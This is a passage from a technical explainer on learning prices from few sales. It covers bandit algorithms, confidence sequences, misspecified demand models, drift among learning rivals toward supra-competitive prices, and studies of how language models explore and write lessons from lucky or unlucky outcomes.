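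Data at one price can never rule out a much higher price in this way, because 52% of a large enough price always exceeds $1.44. The shop needs a second test at a higher price. If it learns that at most 20% of visitors buy at $5, it can rule out prices from $5 up to $7.20.

Misra and colleagues built these deductions into a UCB algorithm. The seller sorts customers into segments by observable characteristics and assumes that customers in a segment have similar limits on what they will pay. For each segment, it finds the highest price at which every observed customer bought and the lowest at which none did. Adding up the segments gives a floor and a ceiling for the profit at each price. The algorithm drops any price whose ceiling is below another's floor, and uses the price-scaled index to choose among the rest.

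They tested it in a simulation based on an earlier field experiment at the recruiting site ZipRecruiter, so no real customer saw the algorithm's prices. The simulation had 7,870 customers a month, 1,000 segments and ten prices from $19 to $399. The algorithm earned 43% more profit during the month of testing than a policy that tests prices first and then settles on one, and 4% more over a year. The annual gain is smaller because both policies charge good prices once testing ends. The month's data amount to about eight customers per segment, spread over ten prices, so the algorithm depends heavily on customers in a segment being alike.

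*Nonparametric Pricing Bandits Leveraging Informational Externalities to Learn the Demand Curve* (Weaver et al., 2025) presents a method that needs no segments. It is a form of Thompson sampling that draws an entire demand curve at random instead of a separate buying rate for each price. The method allows only curves on which nearby prices have similar demand and demand never rises with price. The table gives the share of the best possible profit that each method earned from its first 500 simulated customers, averaged over populations with mostly low, mostly medium and mostly high price limits.

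| Prices on the list | UCB | Thompson sampling | Thompson sampling with falling demand curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69.0% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| 10 | 61.3% | 74.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 39.0% | 37.8% | 92.0% |

The differences were largest when most customers had low limits. In that case, with ten prices, UCB earned 13.5% of the best profit, Thompson sampling 47%, and the falling-curve method 83%. The index gives high prices wide confidence margins, so UCB showed hundreds of visitors prices that almost nobody would pay.

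These algorithms do not always beat simpler ones early on. Rawat ran several of them with 100 prices and customers modeled on those of Misra and colleagues. After 10,000 customers, a simple rule that charges a random price to one customer in ten had lost about 6% of the best possible revenue, against 11% for Thompson sampling and 28% for UCB1. After 200,000 customers, Thompson sampling had lost about 2% and UCB1 had lost 13%. Dropping dominated prices cut UCB1's loss to 9%, and adding tuned margins cut it to 1.5%.

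Data from one price are most useful when the seller has only a few candidate demand curves. In the method of Tehrani and colleagues, the seller charges the best price under whichever curve makes past sales most probable. In the earlier two-curve example, it would charge only 0.78 or 1.33 and never the uninformative price of 1. One curve predicts that 70% of customers buy at 0.78 and 20% at 1.33, while the other predicts 57% and 40%, so every customer helps tell the curves apart. Like the variants of myopic pricing that avoid the uninformative price, this method keeps total regret below a fixed limit if one of the candidate curves is true.

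### Checking after every sale

Ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size set in advance, but a pricing agent is more likely to look at the data after every visitor and stop when the result looks clear.

Suppose exactly half of visitors buy at $3, and the agent is testing whether the share is above or below half. If it waits for 20 visitors and computes the exact interval once, that interval wrongly excludes 50% about 4% of the time. If it computes the interval after each visitor and stops the first time 50% falls outside, it reaches a wrong conclusion within 20 visitors 10.7% of the time. For example, it stops after six visitors if they all buy or all decline, which happens about once in 32 attempts.

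Each check is another chance for random variation to make the interval miss the true value, and an agent that stops at that point never collects the later data that would have corrected the error. The error rate grows with the number of checks. For normally distributed measurements, ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level give a false result 19% of the time, and a hundred give one 37% of the time. With no limit on the number of checks, a false result is certain eventually.

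### Averages from data the seller selected

The seller's choices can also distort simple averages. Suppose half of visitors would pay $3.50. The shop offers that price to one visitor, stops offering it after a refusal, and offers it to one more visitor after a sale. The recorded buying rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time. It averages 37.5%, though every visitor had a 50% chance of buying.

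The estimate is too low because the shop stops testing a price after an unlucky start and never corrects the error, whereas after a lucky start it keeps testing and the luck evens out. UCB and Thompson sampling reduce this bias by returning to unpromising prices, but they still collect more data on prices that started well. A shop that stops at the first sale overestimates the rate instead. Showing $3.50 to a second visitor only if the first refuses gives an average recorded rate of 62.5% when the true rate is 50%.

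Choosing the price with the best record also tends to exaggerate its purchase rate. If half of visitors buy at each of three prices and four people see each price, the highest of the three observed rates averages about 71%. A shop that forecasts sales from that rate will tend to order too many cans. The purchase rate among visitors who arrive after the choice is an unbiased estimate, as long as the shop decides in advance how many of them to count.

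### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of ranges, one computed after each customer, built so that in at least 95% of cases every range in the series covers the true value. The seller can check it at any time and stop for any reason.

One construction for yes-or-no sales uses the same starting belief as Thompson sampling. For each candidate buying rate r, the seller computes

(average probability of the observed decisions over all rates from 0% to 100%) / (their probability if the rate is r)

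If r is the true rate, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and on average the next customer leaves it unchanged. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. So the seller can rule out any r whose ratio reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever ruling out the true rate.

For the shop with three buyers among four visitors, this range runs from about 14% to 99.7%, compared with 19% to 99% for the ordinary exact interval. With 200 buyers among 400 visitors, it is 50% plus or minus 8.4 points, compared with plus or minus 4.9 for the ordinary interval. Ruling out a rate of 50% takes eight refusals in a row instead of six. Paes Leme and colleagues use wide intervals with the same kind of guarantee in their binary search.

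The guarantee also holds when the seller chooses prices in response to earlier sales, since the next visitor's chance of buying at a given price doesn't depend on why the seller chose it. Raising the threshold from 20 to 60 gives 95% confidence in the ranges for three prices at once. Raising it doesn't correct for a buying rate that changes over time.

### Optimism for tests, caution for commitments

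The next table applies this method to the 27 visitors, with a threshold of 20 for each price.

| Price | Buyers | Range for the buying rate | Revenue per visitor at the low end | Revenue per visitor at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 3 of 5 | 10%–97% | $0.25 | $2.42 |
| $3.00 | 10 of 20 | 20%–80% | $0.61 | $2.39 |
| $3.50 | 0 of 2 | 0%–87% | $0 | $3.05 |

The $3.50 price ranks first and $3.00 last by their upper confidence bounds, and the order reverses by their lower bounds. A seller deciding which price to try should use the upper bounds, because a test at $3.50 would lose at most a few sales and the seller can reverse it the next morning.

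A seller deciding what to assert, or how much stock to buy, should look at the low ends of the confidence intervals. At nine visitors a day, the observed rate at $3.00 implies 135 cans a month, while the low end implies about 55. How close the order should be to 55 depends on what happens to unsold stock. Soda keeps for months, so ordering 100 cans risks little. For sandwiches, an order near the low end is safer.

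Caution also suits a seller who must set a price from an old sales log and can't run tests. Rawat describes the standard approach, called the pessimism principle, which subtracts a penalty from each option's estimated value and makes the penalty larger where the log has less data. Without the penalty, an algorithm tends to choose options that the log hardly covers, because estimates based on little data are the most likely to be far too high. Even with the penalty, the seller can't reliably find the best price if the log has no sales near it.

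Using either end for the other's purpose causes problems. A shop that always charged the price with the best low end would stay at $3.00, since untested prices have a low end of zero, and it would stop learning, much as a myopic seller does. A shop that ordered stock based on the high ends would fill its fridge with cans to sell at $3.50, a price at which nobody has yet bought one.

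## Applying a few sales to other prices, customers and times

A confidence interval for the buying rate at $3 describes the visitors who saw that price, in the weeks when they saw it. To predict sales at other prices, to other customers or at later times, the shop has to make assumptions that the interval doesn't account for, and these can be badly wrong even when the interval is narrow.

### Prices nobody has tried

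Suppose a new shop shows $1.00 to 20 visitors and $1.50 to another 20. Eighteen buy at the lower price and 17 at the higher. Sellers usually test only a few prices. As *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) points out, an algorithm therefore typically has to assume a formula for demand at other prices, and a straight line is one of the most common. Another is the S-shaped logit curve, on which each extra dollar multiplies the odds of a sale by the same factor.

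A straight line and a logit curve can both pass exactly through the shop's two observations. The line gives the probability of a sale at a price of p dollars as 1 − 0.1p. On the logit curve, the odds of a sale are 9 to 1 at $1.00, and each extra dollar multiplies them by about 0.4.

| Price | Line: buying rate | Revenue per visitor | Logit: buying rate | Revenue per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
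| $1.00 | 90% | $0.90 | 90% | $0.90 |
| $1.50 | 85% | $1.28 | 85% | $1.28 |
| $2.85 | 72% | $2.04 | 62% | $1.76 |
| $5.00 | 50% | $2.50 | 18% | $0.91 |

The best price is $5.00 on the line and $2.85 on the logit curve. If the logit curve is right, a shop that charges $5.00 gives up almost half of the maximum revenue. If the line is right, a shop that charges $2.85 gives up 18%. At $1.25 the two curves differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Estimating demand between tested prices is therefore fairly safe here, but estimating it far beyond them isn't.

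Chance makes this worse. If one more of the 20 visitors had refused to buy at $1.50, the best price would drop to $2.75 on the straight line and $1.90 on the logit curve.

### How a wrong line can find the right price

More visitors at $1.00 and $1.50 wouldn't tell the shop which formula to use, but it may not need to know. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, show that a seller who wrongly believes in a straight line can still end up at the best price. Their seller works in stages:

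1. Charge the price that currently looks best to one batch of customers, and a slightly different price to a second batch of the same size.
2. Fit a straight line to these two batches only.
3. Move to the best price on that line, then repeat with larger batches and a smaller gap between the two prices.

Suppose the logit curve is true, the shop starts at $5.00, and the buying rates have no chance variation. The line through the buying rates at $5.00 and a price very close to it gives a best price of about $3.16. Repeating the steps at $3.16 gives $2.78, then $2.87, then $2.84, which is within a cent of the true best price.

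This works because two neighboring prices reveal the height and the slope of the true curve at that point. The price stops moving only where the fitted line's best price is the current price p, which requires

D(p) + p × D′(p) = 0

where D′(p) is the slope of the true demand curve. That is also the condition for the true best price. Anywhere else, the fitted line points toward higher true revenue. It can be far off at distant prices without doing any harm, because the shop uses it only to choose its next step.

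The proof requires that the demand curve not bend too sharply. Exponential curves always qualify. Logit curves qualify if, at every price the seller may charge, fewer than three quarters of customers buy, which in this shop means prices above about $2.19. The gap between the two prices must shrink slowly enough that the seller can still measure the slope from the growing batches. With the right schedule, regret grows no faster than √T × (log T)², close to the slowest growth possible for a seller who correctly believes that demand is a line.

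Besbes and Zeevi also simulated a simpler version that refits every two periods and keeps all its data. With moderate noise, it earned 87% of the best possible revenue over 100 periods when true demand was linear, 93% when it was exponential and 87% when it was logit. With twice the noise and half the gap between prices, the share for logit demand fell to 69%. Tripling that narrow gap raised it to 91%, so the seller had lost money mainly by varying its price too little.

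The result is less useful to a shop with few customers. Near $2.85, a 25-cent difference in price changes the buying rate by about 5.5 percentage points. Measuring that change with a standard error one-fifth its size takes about 4,000 visitors at each price.

Some ordinary habits also break the method:

- **Always using the same test prices.** A shop that fits a line to tests at $1.00 and $1.50 will keep concluding that $5.00 is best, with growing confidence. The basic version of the growing-cycles policy has this weakness if its formula is wrong.
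- **Keeping old data from distant prices.** In simulations with exponential demand and a best price of 2, sellers who started at 4.5 and fitted a line to their whole history most often ended near 2.75 after 10,000 periods. Those who used only the latest batch ended around 2.
- **Estimating only one number.** A seller who assumes that everybody would take a free can, and estimates only the slope, can settle only where half of visitors buy. In this shop that is $3.37.

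Fixing the demand at a price of zero helped earlier, when demand really was a straight line. With the wrong formula, the price may not settle. In one of Besbes and Zeevi's examples, it swings around 4.1 forever, although the best price is 3.27 and demand never changes. They warn that such a seller could mistake the swings for a changing market.

### Customers the shop hasn't met

Selection means people are in the data for reasons related to what the seller wants to measure. Everyone in the soda shop's log was willing to pay at least $3. Under the steep demand curve, 83% of those buyers would also have paid $3.25, but only 28% of all visitors would.

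Early customers can differ from later ones even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose 30 of the first 40 visitors come from the gym next door, where 80% of people would buy at $3, and ten come from an office where 30% would. The shop sells to 27 of them, or 68%. If the next 40 are 30 office workers and ten gym members, it will sell to about 17, or 43%.

An agent can also overestimate later sales of a product that people buy only once. Suppose a shop has 100 regular customers whose maximum prices for a souvenir mug are spread evenly between $0 and $60. At $30, half of them buy in the first month. An agent that expected half of the remaining 50 to buy the next month would stock 25 mugs and sell none, because everybody willing to pay $30 already has one.

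Repeat visits by the same people reduce the effective sample size. If each person makes m visits, and r is the correlation between one person's decisions, then n visits give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For example, if ten people each visit four times and r is 0.5, their 40 visits are equivalent to about 16 independent ones. If 75% of the visits end in a purchase, the 95% interval for the buying rate widens from 59%–87% to 48%–93%.

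#### Splitting 40 sales eight ways

An agent could respond to these differences by setting a separate price for each group. Suppose 40 of the shop's 80 visitors bought at $3, and the shop sorts all 80 into eight equal segments, such as students, office workers and tourists.

| Group | Buyers | 95% interval for the buying rate |
|---|---|---|
| All visitors | 40 of 80 | 39%–61% |
| One segment | 5 of 10 | 19%–81% |
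| One segment, with 95% confidence in all eight intervals at once | 5 of 10 | 12%–88% |

The shop would need 640 visitors to estimate each segment as precisely as it now estimates the whole. Segments with the same true buying rate will also show different rates by chance. If every segment's true rate is 50%, there is still a 60% chance that at least one shows a rate of 20% or less, or 80% or more, so an agent looking for differences between segments will usually find one even when none exists.

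The shop can compromise between one estimate for everybody and eight separate ones by moving each segment's observed rate part of the way toward the overall rate, and further when the segment has little data. Suppose true rates vary between segments with a standard deviation of ten points. A segment in which eight of ten visitors bought should then get an estimate of about 59%, not 80%. If 80 of 100 had bought, the estimate would be 74%. But the shop has to guess how much segments really differ, because 80 visitors provide little evidence of that.

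A seller can also fit a single demand model that includes features such as the customer's age or the time of day, so that every sale helps to estimate the whole model. Wang, Talluri and Li (2021), in *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates*, prove that regret then grows at most like d√T for d features and T customers, up to logarithmic factors, whatever order the customers arrive in. Going from two features to eight quadruples this bound.

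A pooled model can also use the wrong formula. In simulations from *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025), a seller who wrongly assumed that features affect demand linearly lost more revenue, and the loss grew with the size of the error. But *Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019) reports that for its method, which pools data across clusters, a wrong formula changed the percentage revenue loss by only 3.48%.

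### Next month

Suppose 150 of 300 visitors bought at $3 over the summer. In autumn the true purchase rate falls to 35%, and ten of the next 30 visitors buy. Pooling all 330 visitors gives an interval of 43%–54%, which excludes the current rate. The last 30 visitors alone give a much wider interval, 17%–53%, that includes it.

A seller therefore has to give old data less weight, though doing so throws away some of its evidence. In *Chasing Demand*, Keskin and Zeevi calculate the lost revenue, or regret, when demand is a straight line whose height and slope can drift. They cap the total drift, measured by the sum of squared changes, at a fixed amount however long the seller trades. Even so, the minimum regret over T customers grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T in a stable market. For 10,000 customers, leaving out constants, those rates give 464 and 100.

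In the hardest case for the seller, demand shifts slightly about T^(1/3) times over T customers, or about 22 times over 10,000. Each shift is so small that finding it loses about as much revenue as ignoring it. Keskin and Zeevi conclude that the seller should let old data lose influence at a steady rate rather than try to detect every shift.

One of their policies uses a moving window. The seller charges each of two test prices once every n customers, where n is proportional to T^(1/3), and estimates demand only from tests among the last n² customers. With their scale constant set to 2, the numbers are:

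| Customers in total | Tests run by the end | Tests still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 456 | 88 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 400 |

With a hundred times as many customers, the useful sample is less than five times as large. Eighty-eight tests split evenly between two prices give 44 at each, enough to measure a buying rate near 50% to within about 15 points. If demand keeps changing substantially for as long as the seller trades, the window of useful sales data stays the same length, and regret (the revenue lost by not always charging the best price) grows in proportion to time, whatever pricing policy the seller uses.

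Sudden changes are easier to handle because the seller can detect them. Keskin and Zeevi's policy runs a short round of tests in every cycle, compares average sales with earlier rounds, and discards all old data if the difference exceeds a threshold. Its regret grows like √T × log T, which is slower than T^(2/3). This advantage appears only in the very long run, because at 10,000 customers the logarithm is large enough to cancel it.

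The revenue lost to drift also depends on the customers. *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (2026) measures change by its effect on the mix of customers the seller gets, so a shift in the tastes of people who rarely visit counts for little. In *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments*, Feng and Rezaeimoghadam (2026) show that if all customers share the same willingness to pay and it drifts by a total of V, regret must grow at least in proportion to √(TV).

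### Rivals who are learning too

A shop's demand also depends on competitors' prices, which many sellers leave out of their models. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers who each fit a line to their own prices and sales, charge the best price according to that line, and then refit it. These sellers can drift to prices above the competitive level without communicating or intending to.

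In one of their examples, each of two sellers sells 1 − (own price) + 0.5 × (rival's price). The competitive (Nash) price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, is 2/3. If the two acted as a monopoly, they would both charge 1.

Suppose both begin with random, unrelated prices averaging 0.50. The drift then works as follows:

1. Because the prices are unrelated, each seller estimates its slope about correctly. Its best price against a rival at 0.50 is 0.625, so both sellers raise their prices at the same time.
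2. When both prices rise by 0.10, a seller loses 0.10 in sales through its own increase and gains 0.05 through its rival's. It observes a loss of 0.05.
3. The seller's model contains only its own price, so the seller concludes that customers are less sensitive to price than they are. It raises its price again, and so does the rival.

If the prices moved in perfect step, each seller would see sales of 1 − 0.5p, for which the best price is 1, the monopoly price. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Baek and colleagues prove that the bias doesn't fade in this setting, because once both sellers charge more than their past averages, neither can be the first to drop below its average.

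With long horizons and very little initial price variation, sellers who start together below the competitive price end at the monopoly price, while those who start between the two prices stay about where they began. Near the boundary, chance affects the outcome. When both sellers started around 0.66, they stayed near the competitive price in about a quarter of 2,500 simulated runs and moved close to the monopoly price in the rest.

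Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 Boston rental apartments as separate sellers, using a demand model fitted to real rents. The median rent ended above the competitive level for most starting points. More random price variation at the start weakened the effect, because it gave each seller more evidence of how its own price alone affected demand.

Continued price testing can remove the bias. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, find that sellers who keep running independent tests converge to the competitive price under certain conditions on demand. If their tests tend to move together and they can't see each other's prices, their prices can settle above that level. Tests can coincide without an agreement between sellers, for instance when repricing software updates many shops on the same schedule. Even independent tests sometimes coincide by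 chance, which temporarily raises prices in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024).

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) shows that the amount of testing also matters. When every seller ignores the others, the shrinking price tests that are enough for a seller without rivals can lead to any of a range of final prices. Tests that never shrink bring prices to the competitive level, but each seller keeps losing money on them. In the paper's simulations, near-monopoly prices appeared when sellers tested at similar rates and disappeared when one tested much more than the other.

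A seller who includes rivals' prices in its model avoids that permanent loss and, in Wu and Zeevi's analysis, earns strictly more than one who leaves them out. With one rival, this means estimating three numbers instead of two, which is hard to do well with 40 sales. Recording the rival's price beside each sale takes almost no effort, though, and without that record the shop can't later separate the effect of its own price from its rival's.

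## How language models learn from a few outcomes

The pricing methods described so far use a fixed rule to learn from each sale. An LLM pricing agent has no such rule, so only experiments can show how much it learns from one sale.

Most research on how models learn from short histories comes from outside pricing. Researchers have had models play guessing games, choose between software tools, plan laboratory experiments and predict coin tosses. Applying the results to pricing agents requires inference, which is safer for some results than for others.

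### Settling on an option too early

Researchers usually test how language models learn from outcomes with a repeated-choice game called the multi-armed bandit. The model chooses from a short list of options, each of which gives a random reward around an average that the prompt doesn't include. After each choice, a program adds the reward to the history in the next prompt. The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) and Thompson sampling are standard solutions to this game. A seller choosing from a short list of prices plays nearly the same game, with revenue as the reward.

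Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave this game to language models from 2024. One of their measures was suffix failure, which means that after some round, the agent never picks the best option again. The soda shop that dropped $3.50 after one refusal and charged $3 from then on would have a suffix failure if $3.50 was the better price. The measure matters because an agent can earn good average rewards for a while after it has permanently abandoned the best option.

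*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes that early work. Without help, most models kept choosing options that had already given high rewards, though some prompts improved GPT-4's choices. Replacing the raw list of past results with a summary of the number of tries and the average reward for each option also helped.

Small changes in wording mattered too. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5, all now old models. When the prompt told the models to maximize their reward by choosing the option with the highest chance of success, they often committed early to a poor option. They explored much better when it told them to maximize their reward by finding out which option had the highest chance. With two options, GPT-4 kept up with UCB and Thompson sampling when the success rates differed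 by 40 percentage points or more, but fell behind when they differed by 20. In the earlier comparison of $3.00 and $3.50, the buying rates differed by only 10 points.

Developers can also train a model to explore. Chen and colleagues did this with two small models from the Qwen 2.5 family, which they trained on games of 50 rounds and tested on games of 300. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model on worked examples of UCB calculations. Another, reinforcement learning, made the model more likely to repeat choices that earned a reward, which it received whenever it chose the option UCB would have chosen. The table gives results for the larger model on a game with five options, over 64 test runs. A greedy choice is the option with the best average so far.

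| Agent | Average reward over 300 rounds | Rounds on the best option | Greedy choices | Runs that never returned to the best option after round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0 of 64 |
| Fine-tuned on UCB examples | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 5 of 64 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 2 of 64 |
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 16 of 64 |

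Training raised the average reward to the level of UCB but also made the models greedier. The difference in suffix failures, five against none, is small for 64 runs and would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the true rates were equal. But the trained models' runs also split, as always-greedy runs do, into one group where the model almost always picked the best option and another where it rarely did.

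The written explanations of the model that Chen and colleagues rewarded for matching UCB offer a clue to why this happened. In 98% of them, the model used a formula close to UCB's, but its margin for an option depended only on how often the agent had tried that option. UCB's margin also grows while the agent tries other options. With the constant that Chen and colleagues used, UCB's margin for an option tried once rises from 0.87 at round 20 to 1.19 at round 300, while the model's stays at 0.42. The model can therefore permanently abandon an option that gives a low reward on its first try.

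Chen and colleagues suggest that the training reward encouraged greedy choices. After the early rounds, UCB mostly picks the option with the best average, so a model can match it most of the time by always picking that option, without learning when UCB makes an exception.

Over the first 50 rounds, the always-greedy agent and UCB earned the same average reward, 0.91, although the greedy agent had given up on the best option in a quarter of its runs. A developer who chose a pricing agent by its average revenue over 50 customers could miss the same weakness. This is an inference, because none of these agents set a price. Sales at one price also give information about nearby prices, while a reward in this game gives information only about the option chosen. The weakness would matter little to a shop that will only ever have 50 customers.

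### Options whose names suggest an answer

UCB knows its options only as numbers, but a language model also reads their names. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested how much the names matter. Their game had three options that paid 75, 50 and 25 on average, and the researchers changed only the labels:

- **Meaningless labels** were random strings such as "f4tjo5".
- **Rank labels** were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest".
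- **Sentiment labels** were adjectives such as "Phenomenal", "Typical" and "Repulsive".
- **World-knowledge labels** let the model guess the reward from general knowledge. In a farming version of the game, they were "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert".

In the helpful condition, the best option had the most promising label. In the misleading condition, the researchers swapped the labels of the best and worst options. They ran three models ten times in each condition and scored them by regret, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. The table below gives the scores for a version of the game in which the model recommended clothes. Each option gave the same reward every time, so one try was enough to learn its value. UCB scored 0.15, which is consistent with trying each option once and then staying with the best in a game of ten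 choices.

| Model | Meaningless labels | Helpful rank labels | Misleading rank labels | Misleading world-knowledge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

With meaningless labels, Qwen and Gemini matched UCB, but OLMo explored poorly unless the prompt described the game as a bandit problem. Helpful rank labels let Qwen and OLMo beat UCB because they chose the right option without using rounds to test the others. When the same labels were misleading, OLMo chose the worst option every time and Qwen nearly every time, although two tries at other options would have corrected them.

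Gemini was much harder to mislead. In the farming game its score never rose above 0.17, and its only large failure came from world-knowledge labels in the clothing game, where the prompt also described the users' preferences and the climate. Austin and colleagues suggest that the other versions may have been too easy for Gemini, and that it may rely more on what words suggest in more complex tasks. Small differences in the table mean little with ten runs per condition, but the gap between 0.16 and 0.90 is too large to be noise.

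The models also explored much more when Austin and colleagues shifted all the rewards below zero, so that the best option gave −25 and the worst −75. In a separate test, the researchers chose the model's first option for it, set the reward to a value between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then switched. The chance of switching jumped for Qwen and OLMo once the reward fell below zero, but the size of the reward had no clear effect. These models seem to treat any positive reward as a good result.

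Pricing agents may behave in similar ways, though this experiment didn't test any. Prices come with words such as "premium", "budget" or "recommended retail price", and a figure like $2.99 has associations of its own. These associations are often right, which is one reason to use a language model for pricing, but an agent may also choose a price that sounds right and isn't. If a supplier's recommended price for soda is $3 and the shop's customers follow the steep demand curve, an agent that behaves like OLMo might charge $3 and never test $2.25. The log would give it no obvious reason to, because it would show positive revenue of about $9 for every day at $3. The agent might try more prices if the log showed each of those days as $1.13 short of the best possible revenue, but the shop would need to know the best price to write such a log.

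Prompts can reduce the problem. A warning that labels might be misleading increased exploration slightly, and adding "Make sure to explore" increased it a lot. Both usually lowered regret when the labels were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, though the size of the effect varied by model and game. The prompt writer therefore has to guess whether the model's first impression is good, which is what the agent was supposed to find out.

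### A chance failure written down as a rule

In bandit games, the program keeps the history and the model only reads it. Many agents also write their own notes. The pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' study, for example, used notes to pass plans and insights from one call to the next. An agent can write a note that treats the result of one lucky or unlucky day as a rule. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how often this happens, using choices between software tools.

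Nakayashiki built 256 small worlds. Each had a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, two tools that could do it, and a log of 180 to 365 past runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In one world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, which is no reason to switch. The generator accepted only worlds where the better tool stayed clearly better after any one more result.

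The experiment then had two stages:

1. A model read a scripted account of the previous run, in which an agent had used one of the two tools and had either succeeded or hit a temporary error. The model wrote a lesson from it, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published system that lets agents learn from their own successes and failures.
2. A new session of the same model saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one saved note. It then named the tool it would use first in the next run.

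The saved note contained one of four things: the lesson from the previous run, a lesson written as if that run had ended the other way, an irrelevant fact, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki fixed and published the protocol in advance, then ran it on 9 October 2026 with 11 current models and collected 90,084 valid answers.

In the main case, the better tool failed through bad luck. The models chose the worse tool in 0.4% of the next runs when they were given an irrelevant note, and in 11.6% when they were given a lesson written from the failure. When the lesson was written as if the run had succeeded, the rate was 0.4%. All of these sessions had the same log of 240 runs, so the lesson added no evidence about the tools and should not have changed the models' choices.

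The failure lesson worsened the models' choices only when it came with the report of the failure. When the same lesson followed a success, the models chose the worse tool in 0.2% of runs. Nakayashiki did not test a note that repeated the failure as a plain fact, without advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of mentioning the failure twice.

Some of the switching was also defensible, because a tool that failed an hour ago may still be broken, and an agent that doesn't know whether failures are independent has a reason to avoid it. In the half of the worlds where the log left this open, the lesson raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by 18.1 percentage points, by Nakayashiki's main measure. In the other half, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The increase there was 4.2 points, and only that increase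 is clearly an error.

#### Differences between models

The effect also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the cases behind the main comparison. The effect was small for Claude Haiku 5.5 (4.7 points) and GPT-6 Luna (3.1 points), and one of the study's two statistical tests didn't confirm it for either. Most of the average effect came from the other six models. The table shows how often each of these six chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one. Its last two columns cover remedies that Nakayashiki tried.

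| Model | Lesson, standard instructions | Irrelevant note | Lesson, told to judge the decision | Lesson, free to change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
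| All 11 models | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

A model's resistance to bad instructions didn't predict its resistance to bad lessons. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 followed the bare instruction to use the worse tool in 0 and 4 of 1,024 answers, respectively, but both followed lessons that models had written based on a chance failure. A developer who tested an agent only by planting a false command in its notes would have judged both models safe.

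The wording of the lessons suggests what went wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure in one lesson as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)", and the next session stayed with the better tool. In three lessons that did cause a switch, the advice was to try the other tool if an error occurred during a run. The next session ignored that condition and applied the advice to its first choice in a new run, before any error had occurred. Nakayashiki didn't count how many lessons followed this pattern.

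#### Lucky successes and the remedies

The reverse case, in which the worse tool had succeeded by luck, showed almost no effect. The models chose that tool again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The effect was largest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none without it. These results rule out a large effect in this setting but don't show that lessons from lucky successes are harmless.

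The instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that somebody made a mistake. After a lucky success, the model may easily avoid the wrong lesson because the log contains clear evidence for the other tool. Nakayashiki didn't test this explanation, and the scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

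The effects of the two remedies fit that explanation. One added three sentences telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the outcome. It cut the average rate from 11.6% to 7.5% and clearly helped three of the six models. The other replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single set, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. It cut the average rate to 3.1% and clearly helped five models. Neither helped Mistral Large 4 much. The failure was bad luck in every world, so the experiment can't show whether a model with these instructions would also ignore a failure that mattered, such as a tool that had broken for good.

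Shops often have this kind of bad luck. At the best price of $2.25, the soda shop sells 4.5 cans a day on average, but if customers arrive independently, it sells two or fewer on about one day in six. The better tool in the sample world failed about as often. A pricing agent that wrote "cut the price when sales are slow" after such a day could keep following that rule in weeks when nothing was wrong. This is a guess, and the risk could be higher or lower than in the sample world. The shop's agent may have no long log to check its notes against, so a note might sway it more. But demand can really change, so a slow day is sometimes worth acting on.

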